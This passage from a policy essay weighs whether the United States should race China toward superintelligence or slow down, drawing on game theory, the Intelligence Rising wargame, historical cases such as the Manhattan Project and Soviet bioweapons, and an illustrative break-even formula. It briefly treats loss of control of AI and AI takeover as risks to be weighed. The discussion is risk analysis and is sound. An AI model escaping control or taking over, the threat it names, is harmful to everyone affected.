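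Reassuring China could also give American developers more time. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a follower that fears the leader less is less willing to sacrifice safety to overtake it, so the leader can be more careful. American public statements have often had the opposite effect. In 2024, for example, Amodei called for democracies to use AI to gain "robust military superiority", and a Chinese official could reasonably take that as a warning.

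### Would the other side hold back too?

The strongest counterargument is that a rival may not match one side's restraint. Hendrycks and colleagues expect any voluntary halt to fail for this reason. Armed forces want the capabilities that a halt would forbid, such as hacking, and without reliable inspections each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. If America halted and its rival did not, America would give up part of its lead and get nothing in return.

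Katzke and Futerman think this reply mistakes what each side wants. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by racing, whatever the other does. They instead compare superintelligence to a trust dilemma, in which each player wants to hold back as long as the other does. In their example, both countries get 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will, so inspections would not have to be perfect.

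That result depends heavily on the payoff of 2 for racing alone. The payoff is low because Katzke and Futerman assume that a country racing alone would still risk war, loss of control and the end of its own democracy. If racing alone were worth 9, a country would need to be at least 50% confident that its rival would hold back before it did the same. If it were worth 12, no amount of trust would be enough, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. People who think America could safely control a superintelligence will choose a high number, which is why they expect any agreement to fail.

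Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which racing would make sense. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if they build one. They also see a 20% chance that China will build one if they don't, which they think would be just as bad as losing control. They would then build their own. An agreement with inspections that cut the chance of China building one to 5% would reverse the decision. Inspections look possible while building a superintelligence requires enormous data centres that satellites can see, but they would become harder if developers learned to use fewer chips or to spread the work over many small sites.

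A country can exercise some kinds of restraint even if its rival does not. Rendall and colleagues recommend that America share what it learns about keeping AI under control, because no country benefits when a rival loses control of its systems. The United States did something similar in the Cold War when it told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised people from using nuclear weapons. Sharing would put America at little disadvantage unless the research also helped China build more capable models, which some safety research might.

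### What happened in 43 games

There is little direct evidence about how people would behave near the end of such a race. Some early evidence comes from *Intelligence Rising*, a tabletop game in which players act as the American and Chinese governments and as AI companies competing to build AI that would transform the world. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024, which totalled nearly 200 hours of play.

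The players usually ended up racing. Companies told governments that they cared about safety but often gave it a lower priority in private. Players frequently stole one another's models and methods. The world tended to split into an American and a Chinese side, and the losing side often used military force to stop the other from deploying its AI. Players did sometimes agree to slow down, usually after governments intervened, but they found it hard to trust one another, and deception was common. Good endings almost always required rivals to cooperate.

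These results fit the fears of preventive attack, but some count against the idea that one winner takes everything. Several teams often reached transformative AI at the same time. Over the years, the facilitators also became more willing to accept a Chinese victory, especially if an agreement guaranteed that Western countries could keep governing themselves. This suggests that the terms on which a country loses may matter as much as whether it loses.

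The evidence is weak, though. It rests on the reflections of the three senior facilitators, who also co-wrote the study, although an independent interviewer questioned them. They created the game partly to make people aware of catastrophic risks from AI, so its rules and players may have made disaster more likely. Players who order an attack don't have to fear real nuclear retaliation. The game also begins with rivals competing to build advanced AI, so it can't show how likely governments are to start a race.

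## Have states faced this choice before?

Governments have previously had to choose between accepting a technology that threatened order at home and risking falling behind a rival. Russia and Austria held back railways and factories, while Britain used soldiers to protect its machines. The United States built an atomic bomb because it feared a German one. It later gave up its biological weapons, while the Soviet Union secretly kept its own.

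### Railways in Russia and Austria

In the early nineteenth century, the rulers of Russia and the Habsburg Empire, which covered Austria, Hungary and much of central Europe, feared revolution more than foreign industrial competition. They expected industry to gather discontented workers in cities and railways to help them move around. Emperor Francis I of Austria refused to approve a steam railway "lest revolution might come into the country". Tsar Nicholas I, who reigned from 1825 to 1855, held back industry for similar reasons.

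Acemoglu and Robinson (2006), in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, use these cases to illustrate a theory of why rulers block technology that would make their countries richer and bring in more tax. They argue that new technology also upsets the arrangements that keep a ruler in power. Nobody can reliably promise to compensate him once he has lost power, so he may choose to rule a poor country securely rather than risk losing power in a richer one.

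In their model, a new technology multiplies output, and therefore tax revenue, by α (alpha). The ruler's advantage over his challengers is μ (mu), and γ (gamma) is how many times larger that advantage is if he keeps the technology out. His chances of staying in power are:

if he allows the technology: ½ + μ

if he blocks it: ½ + γμ − (α − 1)

Both chances have a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. The last term is there because people have more reason to replace a ruler who denies them growth. The ruler allows the technology if α times his first chance is at least equal to his second. In the table, which uses invented values, the technology raises output by 20% (α = 1.2) and γ is 5.

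| Ruler's advantage (μ) | Keeps power if he allows it | Keeps power if he blocks it | Value of allowing | Value of blocking | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (insecure) | 50% | 30% | 0.60 | 0.30 | Allows |
| 0.1 (fairly secure) | 60% | 80% | 0.72 | 0.80 | Blocks |
| 0.5 (fully secure) | 100% | 100% | 1.20 | 1.00 | Allows |

The rulers who block technology are those with a good deal of power that they could still lose. Acemoglu and Robinson put the Russian and Austrian monarchs in this group. Insecure rulers can't risk denying people growth, and fully secure ones have nothing to fear from it. The aristocrats of Britain, and of Germany after about 1850, were secure enough to let industry grow. Rulers are also more likely to block technology when power is worth more to them, as it was where landowners lived off serfs.

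A foreign threat can change the decision, because a backward country is easier to conquer. Suppose the ruler in the middle row has a 60% chance of avoiding invasion if he allows the technology and 50% if he blocks it. Allowing it is now worth 0.72 × 0.6, or about 0.43, and blocking it is worth 0.80 × 0.5, or 0.40. He therefore allows it, although he is as afraid of his own people as before.

Russia did much the same after losing the Crimean War of 1853–1856 to Britain, France and their allies. Russia had no railway to Crimea, so it sent supplies by cart, while the British built a short line there during the siege of Sevastopol. The next tsar, Alexander II, freed the serfs, reformed the courts and began building railways on a large scale. Acemoglu and Robinson think his motives were defensive.

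The delay had left Russia far behind Britain. They reproduce an index of industrial output per person, on which Britain in 1900 scores 100. Britain's output per person was less than three times Russia's in 1800 (16 against 6) and eight times Russia's in 1860 (64 against 8). In 1913 it was still nearly six times Russia's (115 against 20).

Industrialisation also brought the unrest that Nicholas I had feared. Acemoglu and Robinson see the 1905 revolution as the culmination of that unrest. That October, a railway strike grew into a general strike, and the tsar had to promise an elected parliament. The monarchy fell in 1917, and what followed came closer to social collapse than any other outcome in these four cases. Petrograd, then the capital, lost more than half its population over the next few years, and a famine in 1921–1922 killed millions.

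But factories were only one cause of the Russian revolutions of 1905 and 1917. Russia was losing a war with Japan in 1905 and had been fighting the First World War for more than two years by 1917, and peasants had wanted more land long before there was much industry. Military defeat also helped to destroy the Habsburg Empire in 1918. Russia had lost the Crimean War partly because it had fallen behind, and its effort to catch up added to the pressures that brought down the monarchy about sixty years later.

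Japan caught up without its government losing control so soon. After American warships arrived in 1853, Japan's leaders industrialised the country quickly. They strengthened the central state and left much of industry to a few families close to the government. But they also gave the armed forces sweeping powers, which contributed to disaster in the twentieth century.

Chinese officials have an even closer example in their own history. Britain won the First Opium War in 1842 and imposed trading terms on China. In 1877 Chinese officials bought a railway that foreign merchants had built near Shanghai without permission, and tore it up. China then lost a war to newly industrialised Japan in 1895. China's industrial output per person fell from 8 in 1750 to 3 in 1913 on the same index. This history is some of the best evidence for the rival-first claim, and it gives Beijing at least as much reason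 as Washington to fear being second.

Acemoglu and Robinson call their own reading of history "necessarily speculative", and some details are imprecise. They say that only one railway line was built under Nicholas I, but a short line from St Petersburg to Tsarskoye Selo opened in 1837 and the line to Moscow in 1851. Arslanov (2016), in *Geography, institutions and the roots of global inequality*, accuses them of systematic bias in choosing and reading cases for their later book, *Why Nations Fail*, though he doesn't examine the railway argument.

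The comparison with AI is weakest on the dangers people fear. In the model, new technology costs nothing and harms nobody except perhaps the ruler, so someone who cared only about the country's output would always adopt it. The model therefore can't show whether a government should hold back a technology that might escape human control. Russia was also behind its rivals and obstructed industry for thirty years, whereas Amodei wants the leading country to slow down for perhaps a year or two, during which it could keep using the AI it already had.

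### Machine-breakers in Britain

European governments often used to side with workers against machines. In the seventeenth century, many cities banned automatic looms because they feared unrest, according to *Automation and its enemies* (2019) by the economists Carl Benedikt Frey and Ebrahim Rahbari. Frey and Rahbari say that British governments were the first to side with inventors against rioters, and that this might explain why Britain industrialised first.

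Frey's explanation for the change is a version of the rival-first claim. According to a *Book review* on the site GreaterWrong, his book *The Technology Trap* (2019) argues that competition between states made governments more willing to permit innovation. A king who banned a loom might prevent unrest among his weavers, but he would lose trade and tax revenue to a neighbour who allowed it, and might eventually lose a war.

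Businesses were already citing competition from rivals to defend new machines in 1791. *Support for Machinery by Yorkshire Cloth Merchants, 1791* (Cloth Merchants of Leeds, 2017) reprints a public notice in which 61 merchants or firms defended new machines for finishing woollen cloth. They wrote that they sold mostly abroad, where they competed with foreign manufacturers who paid low taxes and half as much for labour. They also worried that merchants elsewhere in England would take their trade. They pointed out that earlier machines had also alarmed workers but had eventually raised wages. If work became scarce, they said, they would give preference to local men who had not opposed the machines.

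The most serious resistance began in 1811 among the Luddites, who named themselves after Ned Ludd, a mythical apprentice said to have smashed his knitting machine. In Nottinghamshire, where the movement started, they complained mainly about pay and quality. *'Engines of Mischief'* (Randall, 2006) explains that some employers were using wide knitting frames, long accepted for other goods, to make cheap stockings cut from flat cloth. The work took less skill and undercut the knitters' rates. In March 1811 protesters broke fifty frames in the village of Arnold. Later that month the employers recommended paying the old prices for properly made stockings, and the agreement seems to have held through the summer.

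Rivalry with France had also helped cause the unrest. Britain had tried to blockade ports Napoleon controlled, which offended the United States, and in 1809 the Americans closed their ports to British ships. Cotton and woollen towns lost important customers, and bad harvests in 1810 and 1811 raised the price of food. Ministers already feared a revolt and, as Randall describes, suspected a secret conspiracy behind the machine-breaking. A government that worries about both a rival and its own people may make the trouble at home worse by acting against the rival.

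The government responded with force. In 1812 Parliament made breaking a stocking frame punishable by death. The following January the authorities hanged 17 men at York, though for murder, robbery and attacking a mill, not under the new law. The government also sent about 12,000 soldiers. Wellington commanded a far larger force in the Peninsular War by 1812, although Macmillan's *The English Luddites and Machine Breaking* repeats a popular claim that Britain was then using fewer soldiers against Napoleon on the continent. Frey compares the 12,000 with the army that Wellington took to the war in 1808.

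The state won, and machines kept spreading. In the long run people became much richer, but many workers did not live to see it. Average real wages stagnated during the Engels' pause, from about 1770 to 1840, and fell for some workers, Frey writes in the Oxford Martin School's *The robot revolution is here. Prepare for workers to revolt*. Someone who started work at 12 in 1780 and died at 60 would have spent their whole working life in that period. Industrialists' rate of profit doubled over the transition, according to Frey and Rahbari. Handloom cotton weavers, who had earned more than 20 shillings a week around 1805, earned less than 10 by 1830. Machines were not the only cause, since war, bad harvests and a growing population also held wages down.

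Foreign competition may not explain the British government's choice. Acemoglu and Robinson point to the security of Britain's aristocrats, many of whom also had money in trade, and mention no foreign threat. Fear of its own people can also hold a government back from industrialising, even when competition pushes it to. France faced the same rivalry as Britain and had a greater need to catch up, but the historian Jeff Horn argues that French governments after 1789 were too afraid of their workers to impose machines as firmly as Britain did.

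Britain also tried to keep its lead by banning the emigration of skilled textile workers until 1824 and the export of many textile machines until 1843. But Samuel Slater, a former apprentice at an English cotton mill, memorized the designs and sailed to America in 1789, and within about a year he had helped build a working mill in Rhode Island. Britain still stayed ahead for decades. Its industrial output per person was three times America's in 1860, though America had overtaken it by 1913. The restrictions often failed, and Britain's accumulated skill and capital probably did more to preserve its lead.

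Today's governments have less freedom to treat displaced workers as Britain did. Most of the Luddites could not vote, and trade unions were illegal. Governments that ignored workers for seventy years would lose many elections today. But AI may affect many occupations at once, while the machines of 1812 threatened particular trades. Much depends on whether people can find other work, as it did in the Captain Swing areas with factory towns nearby.

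### The German bomb that wasn't there

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, began with a reasonable fear that Hitler might get one first. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and refugee physicists in Britain and America warned of the danger. In the summer of 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago, wrote that the Germans might be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before America's would be ready. He had no intelligence about German work and assumed that the Germans knew what the Americans knew.

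The government worried less about upheaval at home than governments do with AI, although the project diverted scarce money, materials and scientists from the rest of the war effort. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, but his colleagues calculated that this was practically impossible. Other scientists feared that the bomb would start an arms race after the war.

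By the end of 1942 the Germans had concluded that a bomb project was unlikely to succeed, according to the Nuclear Museum. They carried on with small-scale research but never built an industrial programme. The Allies took much longer to find out:

| Date | What the Allies knew or said |
|---|---|
| End of 1943 | British intelligence concludes that Germany has no serious bomb programme. |
| January 1944 | General Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project, agrees that a German bomb is unlikely but refuses to treat the matter as settled. |
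| June 1944 | Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, tells members of Congress about the race with Germany in the past tense. |
| November 1944 | Captured papers convince Samuel Goudsmit, scientific head of the Alsos intelligence mission, that Germany has no bomb and won't have one soon. |
| Spring 1945 | Allied teams seize the remaining German laboratories, materials and scientists, which removes the last serious doubt. |

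Goudsmit later called the November papers "irrefutable documentary evidence", as quoted in the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*. The first test of an American bomb came eight months after that November.

Groves had an understandable reason to continue in 1944, because failing to find a German programme didn't prove that none existed, and a German bomb would have been catastrophic. But this reason grew weaker as the Americans learned how many people, factories and power stations a bomb required, since Germany could hardly have hidden anything similar while Allied planes bombed its industry.

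Nobody had decided in advance what evidence would be enough to stop the project, and by then it had other purposes. Officials were planning to use the bomb against Japan, which had no serious prospect of building one, and some were thinking about the advantage it would give them over the Soviet Union. They had also spent most of the project's eventual cost of about $2 billion. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Los Alamos laboratory at the end of 1944 because he thought the German danger had been the whole reason to be there. He is the only scientist known to have left for that reason.

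The bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 killed more than 100,000 people, and Japan surrendered within days of the second. America was the only nuclear power for the next four years. It still could not stop the Soviet Union from tightening its hold on eastern Europe or blockading West Berlin in 1948, partly because it had few bombs and did not want another war. The Soviets tested their own bomb in August 1949, with help from spies inside the Manhattan Project. Even a monopoly on the world's most powerful weapon did not give America lasting dominance. Believers in a decisive strategic advantage would reply that a superintelligence could act much faster than America could build bombs in the 1940s.

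Fear of a Chinese lead in AI is better founded than fear of a German bomb was after 1942. Chinese companies release strong models that anyone can test, so the competitor clearly exists. The Manhattan Project is more useful as a warning about fears of a secret Chinese programme, or of a Chinese government sprint to superintelligence. Evidence against such fears may build up for years without changing policy, especially once a project has large budgets and new purposes. AI projects also have paying customers, which gives their owners another reason to continue.

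### A weapon one side gave up

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and destroy its stocks. The country had spent more than 25 years developing them, and officials knew that the Soviet Union had a programme too. The American public was increasingly angry about chemical and biological weapons, particularly after a nerve-gas test in Utah apparently killed thousands of sheep in 1968.

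Nixon could make this decision without trusting the Soviets. His advisers considered germs poor weapons for a superpower, because they act slowly, depend on the wind and can infect the attacker's own side. America already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Continued research might also have shown poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass killing, and America had more to lose than to gain from the spread of such weapons.

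In 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and many other countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons but has no system of inspections. The Soviet government then secretly expanded its programme. Much of the new work took place at Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug and vaccine business. Over the next two decades the programme employed tens of thousands of people, who produced anthrax and smallpox as weapons and tried to make other germs resistant to antibiotics.

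The Soviets cheated partly because many of their officials didn't believe Nixon. They assumed America had moved its own programme into secret laboratories. The former American diplomat Raymond Garthoff argued in 2000 that American intelligence had encouraged this belief by passing false information to the Soviets through double agents. It is hard to know how much this mattered, since the Soviet programme was already large. But a government's restraint is less likely to reassure a rival that it is also trying to deceive.

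The Soviet Union seems to have gained very little. There is no good evidence that it used the new weapons in a war or that they changed the outcome of any crisis. They couldn't deter the United States either, because a threat works only if the other side knows about it. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who published a long history of the programme in 2012, found little evidence of how the Soviet armed forces meant to use many of the weapons. The programme also consumed money and talent while the Soviet economy was struggling.

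The Soviet biological weapons programme killed Soviet citizens. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed. The United States later paid to help secure the laboratories and find civilian work for their scientists, so that they would not sell their knowledge.

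Restraint ended up doing the United States little harm, but it was risky. America ended routine smallpox vaccination in 1972, while the Soviet Union was preparing smallpox for use in war. A smallpox attack in a major war could have killed millions of unprotected Americans. The convention did nothing to reveal the danger, and American intelligence greatly underestimated it for years. Nuclear deterrence may have kept the Soviets from using the germs, or they may never have had occasion to.

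This is the most encouraging of the four cases for anyone who wants America to hold back on AI, but AI differs from biological weapons in an important way. Nixon could easily give up biological weapons because he thought they were of little use. AI is useful to almost every business and army, so a country would lose more by giving it up and gain more by cheating. Compliance would be easier to check, however, because training a frontier model still takes a huge data centre, whereas a laboratory can grow anthrax in an ordinary-looking factory.

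### What four cases can support

States lost the most through restraint when they spent decades holding back a technology that could improve the whole economy. They lost little when the technology was a weapon they hardly needed. AI is more like railways than like such a weapon, which supports the case for hurrying. But slowing the development of stronger models for a year or two, while businesses continue to adopt existing ones, would be much milder than what Nicholas I did. That makes his example a weak argument against such a slowdown, though a good one against shutting AI out.

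Governments were also bad at judging what their rivals were doing. America overestimated Germany's bomb programme and underestimated the Soviet germ programme, so a policy of constant alarm or constant trust would have served it badly. Better intelligence would have helped in both cases, as would deciding beforehand what evidence should change the policy. Rivals are harder to judge in a security dilemma like the one in AI, because each side's secrecy leads the other to assume the worst.

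The cases do not show how often restraint ends badly. Only two involve a deliberate choice to hold back, if Russia and Austria count as one, and restraint ended badly in one and did little harm in the other. Even if those two were a random sample, the usual 95% confidence interval for the share of cases in which restraint ends badly would run from about 1% to 99%. They are not a random sample, because writers remember these episodes for their dramatic endings, and a different choice of cases could make either side look wiser. The historical record also can't include a race that killed everyone, since nobody would have survived to write it down.

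## How can the two dangers be weighed against each other?

The third premise of the rival-first argument is that a rival's use of its power would be worse than the social harm of moving fast. People who argue about this are often only saying which danger frightens them more. In *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations*, McMahan (1986) noticed the same habit in the Cold War debate over nuclear weapons. Opponents of the weapons tended to fear nuclear war more than the Soviet Union, supporters tended to fear the Soviet Union more, and each camp dwelt on its own fear and played down the other's. It helps to ask first how bad each outcome would be, and only then how much racing changes the chance of each.

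### How bad would each outcome be?

A rival's lead could mean anything from a modest edge to dominance over everyone else, so the table treats those separately.

| | Collapse at home | A rival with an edge | A rival that dominates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Hunger, violence and early deaths, with no working government to help | Lost markets and influence, and a weaker position in a regional war | Loss of self-government, with only the rights the rival allows |
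| Duration | Years to generations | Years to decades | Unknown, possibly very long |
| Reversibility | Survivors can rebuild, often under a dictatorship at first | The country can catch up | Perhaps none, if AI keeps the rival in power |
| People affected | Mainly the country's own, plus its trading partners and allies | Some industries, the armed forces and the rival's smaller neighbours | Nearly everyone, including the rival's own citizens |
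| Who loses most | People without savings, the old and the sick | Exporters, and places such as Taiwan | Dissidents, minorities and people used to governing themselves |

Collapse is worse than falling behind a rival in AI. A country that has lost its lead still has hospitals, police and elections. In Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, Scott Alexander argues that if AI is a technology like electricity or cars, being behind might decide a badly timed war, but otherwise a country can copy the technology and catch up. A collapsed state has much more to rebuild. Somalia's central government fell in 1991, and no permanent government replaced it until 2012.

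That ranking can reverse if AI causes only instability at home, which is more likely than collapse. Losing a war over Taiwan could well be worse than ten years of angry politics.

Whether domination by a rival is worse than collapse depends mostly on how long the domination lasts. Suppose collapse takes away half of what makes life good for 25 years, and domination takes away a tenth of it for as long as it lasts. If a year with nothing taken away is worth 100 points, the loss from collapse is 1,250 points (50 × 25) and the loss from domination is 10 points a year, so domination becomes the greater loss after 125 years. These numbers are invented, and someone who values self-government more highly would put the loss from domination higher. If domination took away a quarter of what makes life good, it would become the greater loss after 50 years.

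### Could a dictatorship last for ever?

The best reason to fear a rival's dominance more than collapse is that the dominance might be permanent. 80,000 Hours' *Stable totalitarianism* describes this danger. By its count, totalitarian governments killed more than 100 million people in the twentieth century, and the Khmer Rouge killed about a quarter of Cambodia's population in four years. So far such governments have fallen through war, resistance or succession problems after a ruler's death. AI might protect a dictator from all three. A big enough lead in AI would deter or defeat foreign armies, and surveillance could catch resistance before it grew. An AI that controlled the army could keep pursuing a dead ruler's aims, with error-correcting software to stop those aims from drifting. The article rates such a future as at least as bad as extinction.

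It also considers such a future unlikely. Its rough calculation puts the risk below 1% over about the next century, partly because it gives a dictator who has the technical means and tries to use them only a 5% chance of succeeding. *David Althaus's Shortform* reports the article's figure as about 1 in 30,000, but Althaus thinks a totalitarian regime is considerably more likely than that to control a significant part of humanity's future. The economist Bryan Caplan has estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand. These estimates describe different events, but the highest is about 1,500 times the lowest, so they are closer to guesses than measurements. They also cover dictators from any country, including democracies that become dictatorships, so China would account for only part of the risk.

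People who rank collapse as worse can point out that those it kills have no later chance of freedom. McMahan made this argument about nuclear war. He wrote that most people under Soviet rule seemed to find their lives worth living, so a war that killed them would be worse for them than Soviet rule. He also cited the historian Michael Howard, who expected any government that emerged from the ruins of a nuclear war to be authoritarian. Civil war and famine in Russia after 1917 similarly ended in a one-party state. A country that collapsed because it raced to protect its freedoms might lose them anyway.

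Both arguments are weaker when applied to AI. A social collapse would probably kill a much smaller share of the population than a nuclear war would. And Soviet rule ended, in eastern Europe only three years after McMahan's essay appeared, whereas the fear about AI is that this kind of rule would not end.

### Whose losses count?

McMahan distinguished three ways to ask whether domination is worse than war. People can ask which they would personally prefer, which would be worse for their country, or which would be worse for everyone, including people not yet born. Governments usually ask the second question, but McMahan thought only the third could support a sound argument about policy.

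In the theory of international relations that Katzke and Futerman use, states care above all about their own survival, so from the national standpoint, being at a rival's mercy is as bad as anything that can happen. But even on that theory, domination can't be worse than human extinction, because no state survives if humanity doesn't. Arthur Compton of the Manhattan Project went further when discussing the fear that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. He said it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. His ranking applies to losing control of a superintelligence but not to social collapse, which leaves survivors.

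If everyone's interests count equally, world domination by one government looks much worse than a collapse in the United States. The collapse would directly affect about 4% of the world's population, while a world government would rule everyone. A collapse would still damage trade everywhere, and it might leave thousands of nuclear weapons without reliable guards. But the likely alternative to Chinese domination may be American domination. In that case, someone in Kenya or Brazil would have a foreign ruler either way, and would lose only as much as Chinese rule is worse than American rule. The online essay *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* considers what life would be like for a non-citizen under each and finds no obvious reason to prefer American rule.

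*How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?* is by a non-American writer who expects average welfare under the Chinese Communist Party to be fairly high. The author suggests that a party nobody could overthrow might police speech less, but admits that authoritarian governments have rarely relaxed even when secure. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten expects more oppression, because robots do not need persuading to carry it out. Another replies that the Party already treats ordinary citizens much less harshly than it did under Mao.

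The author still prefers an American lead, mainly because open societies seem better at changing their minds about morality, as they did over the treatment of women and minorities. The author cites Taiwan as evidence that the obstacle to such change in China is the Party's system of government, not Chinese culture. A commenter whose family has a history with the Party slightly preferred a Chinese-led future, but thought both futures very risky. These are individual judgements about societies that don't exist yet, so they show only that the answer is less obvious to people outside America than to people inside it.

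| Whose losses count | If the rival has an edge | If the rival dominates |
|---|---|---|
| The country's own citizens | Collapse is worse. | Domination is worse if it lasts for many generations, and may be milder if it doesn't. |
| Everyone in the world | Collapse is probably worse. | Domination is worse than a balance of power. It is hard to rank if the alternative is domination by the other side. |

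### Building the same powers at home

Karp warns that Americans would have fewer rights if China led, but he assumes that racing would leave their rights intact, which it might not. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, Amodei wrote in January 2026 that autocrats could use four technologies against their own people: swarms of autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, propaganda tailored to each person over years, and strategic advice from AI. He wants democracies to use AI for defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries".

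That line is easier to draw for some technologies than for others. A country can defend itself without reading its citizens' messages, but it is much harder to deter an enemy's drone swarm without a swarm of one's own, which a government could also turn on a crowd at home. Katzke and Futerman add that if nothing could restrain the people who controlled a superintelligence, citizens could hope for "enlightened despotism" at best.

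Suppose racing lowers the chance of foreign domination by two percentage points but raises the chance of a home-grown dictatorship by one. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the added risk cancels half the benefit. Supporters of racing can reply that a home-grown dictatorship would be easier to prevent or reverse, because officers and officials might refuse to act against their neighbours. This holds while people staff the army and the police, but not if AI replaces them. A legislature could also ban mass surveillance without slowing the development of better models, so the risk of dictatorship is a stronger argument against racing without limits on the state than against racing itself.

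### A break-even rule

A ranking of outcomes does not settle what to do, because racing makes one danger more likely and the other less likely. Let Δc be the amount by which racing raises the chance of collapse, and Δr the amount by which it lowers the chance of the rival leading. If C is the loss from collapse and R is the loss from a rival lead, racing costs Δc × C and saves Δr × R. It is therefore the better choice only if:

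R / C > Δc / Δr

The right-hand side gives the smallest loss from a rival lead, relative to the loss from collapse, that would justify racing. All the inputs below are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

| | Chance of collapse if racing | Chance of collapse if slowing | Chance of rival lead if racing | Chance of rival lead if slowing | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing costs a lot of the lead | 6% | 3% | 15% | 25% | 0.3 |
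| Slowing costs little of the lead | 6% | 3% | 15% | 17% | 1.5 |

If slowing adds 10 percentage points to the rival's chance of taking the lead, racing is right if a rival lead would be at least 30% as bad as collapse. If slowing adds only 2 points, a rival lead would have to be at least 1.5 times as bad as collapse. The rival and its intentions are the same in both cases.

The formula also shows how the four premises fit together. Δr depends on whether restraint would lose the country its lead. R depends on how much power the lead gives and how the rival would use it. Δc measures the harm that racing does at home. A person can be right about the rival's character and still be wrong to race if Δr is small. Astral Codex Ten argues that light safety rules would affect the race so little that even the sign of the effect is uncertain. If Δr is zero or negative, refusing those rules does harm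 and brings no benefit.

R is an average over rivals that gain an edge and rivals that dominate. The values are again invented, with collapse counted as 1, an edge as 0.1 and domination as 5. If a rival that leads has a chance d of turning its lead into domination, the average loss is 0.1 + 4.9d. This passes the threshold of 0.3 when d is above about 4%, and the threshold of 1.5 when d is above about 29%. In the first case a fairly small chance of domination is enough to justify racing, which is why so many people who accept the rival-first claim talk about superintelligence. Alexander complains that some of them are inconsistent, treating AI as too ordinary to need safety work but so extraordinary that the race must not be lost.

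### When collapse hands over the lead

The simple rule treats collapse and a rival lead as separate events, but a country that collapses would probably lose its lead as well. Suppose the rival then leads with a probability of 80%, and the figures of 15% and 25% hold only if there is no collapse. The rival's total chance of leading is:

if the country races: 0.06 × 0.80 + 0.94 × 0.15 = 18.9%

if it slows: 0.03 × 0.80 + 0.97 × 0.25 = 26.7%

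Racing now lowers the rival's chance by about 7.8 points instead of 10, which raises the threshold from 0.3 to about 0.39. The change is larger if slowing gives up little of the lead. If the rival's chance without a collapse is 17% when the country slows, its total chance is 18.9% whether the country races or slows. Racing would then double the risk of collapse without lowering the rival's chance, so it would not be worthwhile however terrible the rival was.

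Milder trouble matters too, because a government facing strikes or riots has less money and attention for laboratories and power stations, and voters who blame AI for their troubles may stop companies from building data centres. If racing makes serious unrest 30 points more likely, and unrest adds 10 points to the rival's chance of leading, then racing gains 7 points instead of 10 and the threshold rises to 0.43. Domestic stability is part of national strength, and Anthropic's paper on the competition with China lists it as one of four fronts.

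The Chinese government seems to act on this idea. *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse*, an essay published in June 2026, notes that Beijing has publicised court rulings that protect workers from losing their jobs to AI. If a company can't dismiss the people an AI system replaces, it has less reason to buy the system, so the rulings slow adoption in a country that is already behind. The author takes this as a sign that China will accept slower AI to pursue other goals. It could also mean that Chinese leaders think the race will be long and that keeping order will help them compete. The author acknowledges that the rulings may matter less in practice than they seem.

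### What else belongs in the sum?

War and loss of control add to the expected harm from racing. If racing raises the chance of losing control of AI by one percentage point, and that would be ten times as bad as collapse, the added harm equals that of a 10-point rise in the chance of collapse. The threshold in the first row of the table then rises from 0.3 to 1.3, or to about 1.7 if collapse can also give the rival the lead. Someone who expects racing to raise the risk of extinction by even one point should therefore support it only if a win by the rival would be very bad.

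The comparison can also include the risk of war. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* notes that President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. His estimate may have been too high, but the bomb that gave America unmatched influence also led to an arms race in which its president thought such odds were realistic.

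Some of what the simple rule leaves out counts against slowing. A rival that led might also lose control of its AI. *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?* predicts that a Chinese lead would be narrow, that both countries would race recklessly, and that less effort would go into preventing an AI takeover. If slowing makes a rival lead 10 percentage points more likely, and a leading rival is 10 points more likely to lose control than America would be, slowing adds one point of risk, which cancels the point that racing added. Slowing also delays any benefits of AI, such as new medicines, and some people would die waiting for them.

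The two outcomes can also happen together, and the combined loss may not equal the sum of their separate losses. If a collapsed country has nothing more to lose to a foreign power, the threshold of 0.39 falls back to about 0.3. If a collapsed country is helpless against a rival that wants to exploit it, making the combined loss twice the sum, the threshold rises to about 1.

### What if nobody knows the odds?

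Uncertainty about a single input is easy to handle. Someone who thinks slowing is equally likely to add 10 points or 2 points to the rival's chance can use the average of 6 points, which gives a threshold of 0.5. Averaging the two thresholds would give 0.9, which is wrong because racing does more good in the case where it lowers the rival's chance by more. People may also distrust any number they write down, which is a deeper problem.

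The philosopher Gregory Kavka proposed a rule for this situation, the Disaster Avoidance Principle, which McMahan discusses. It applies when a person can say which of two disasters is worse and which is more likely, but has no reliable figures for either. Kavka argued that it is then rational to choose the option least likely to lead to disaster. He thought this supported keeping nuclear weapons, because he considered Soviet domination of a disarmed America more likely than nuclear war if America stayed armed.

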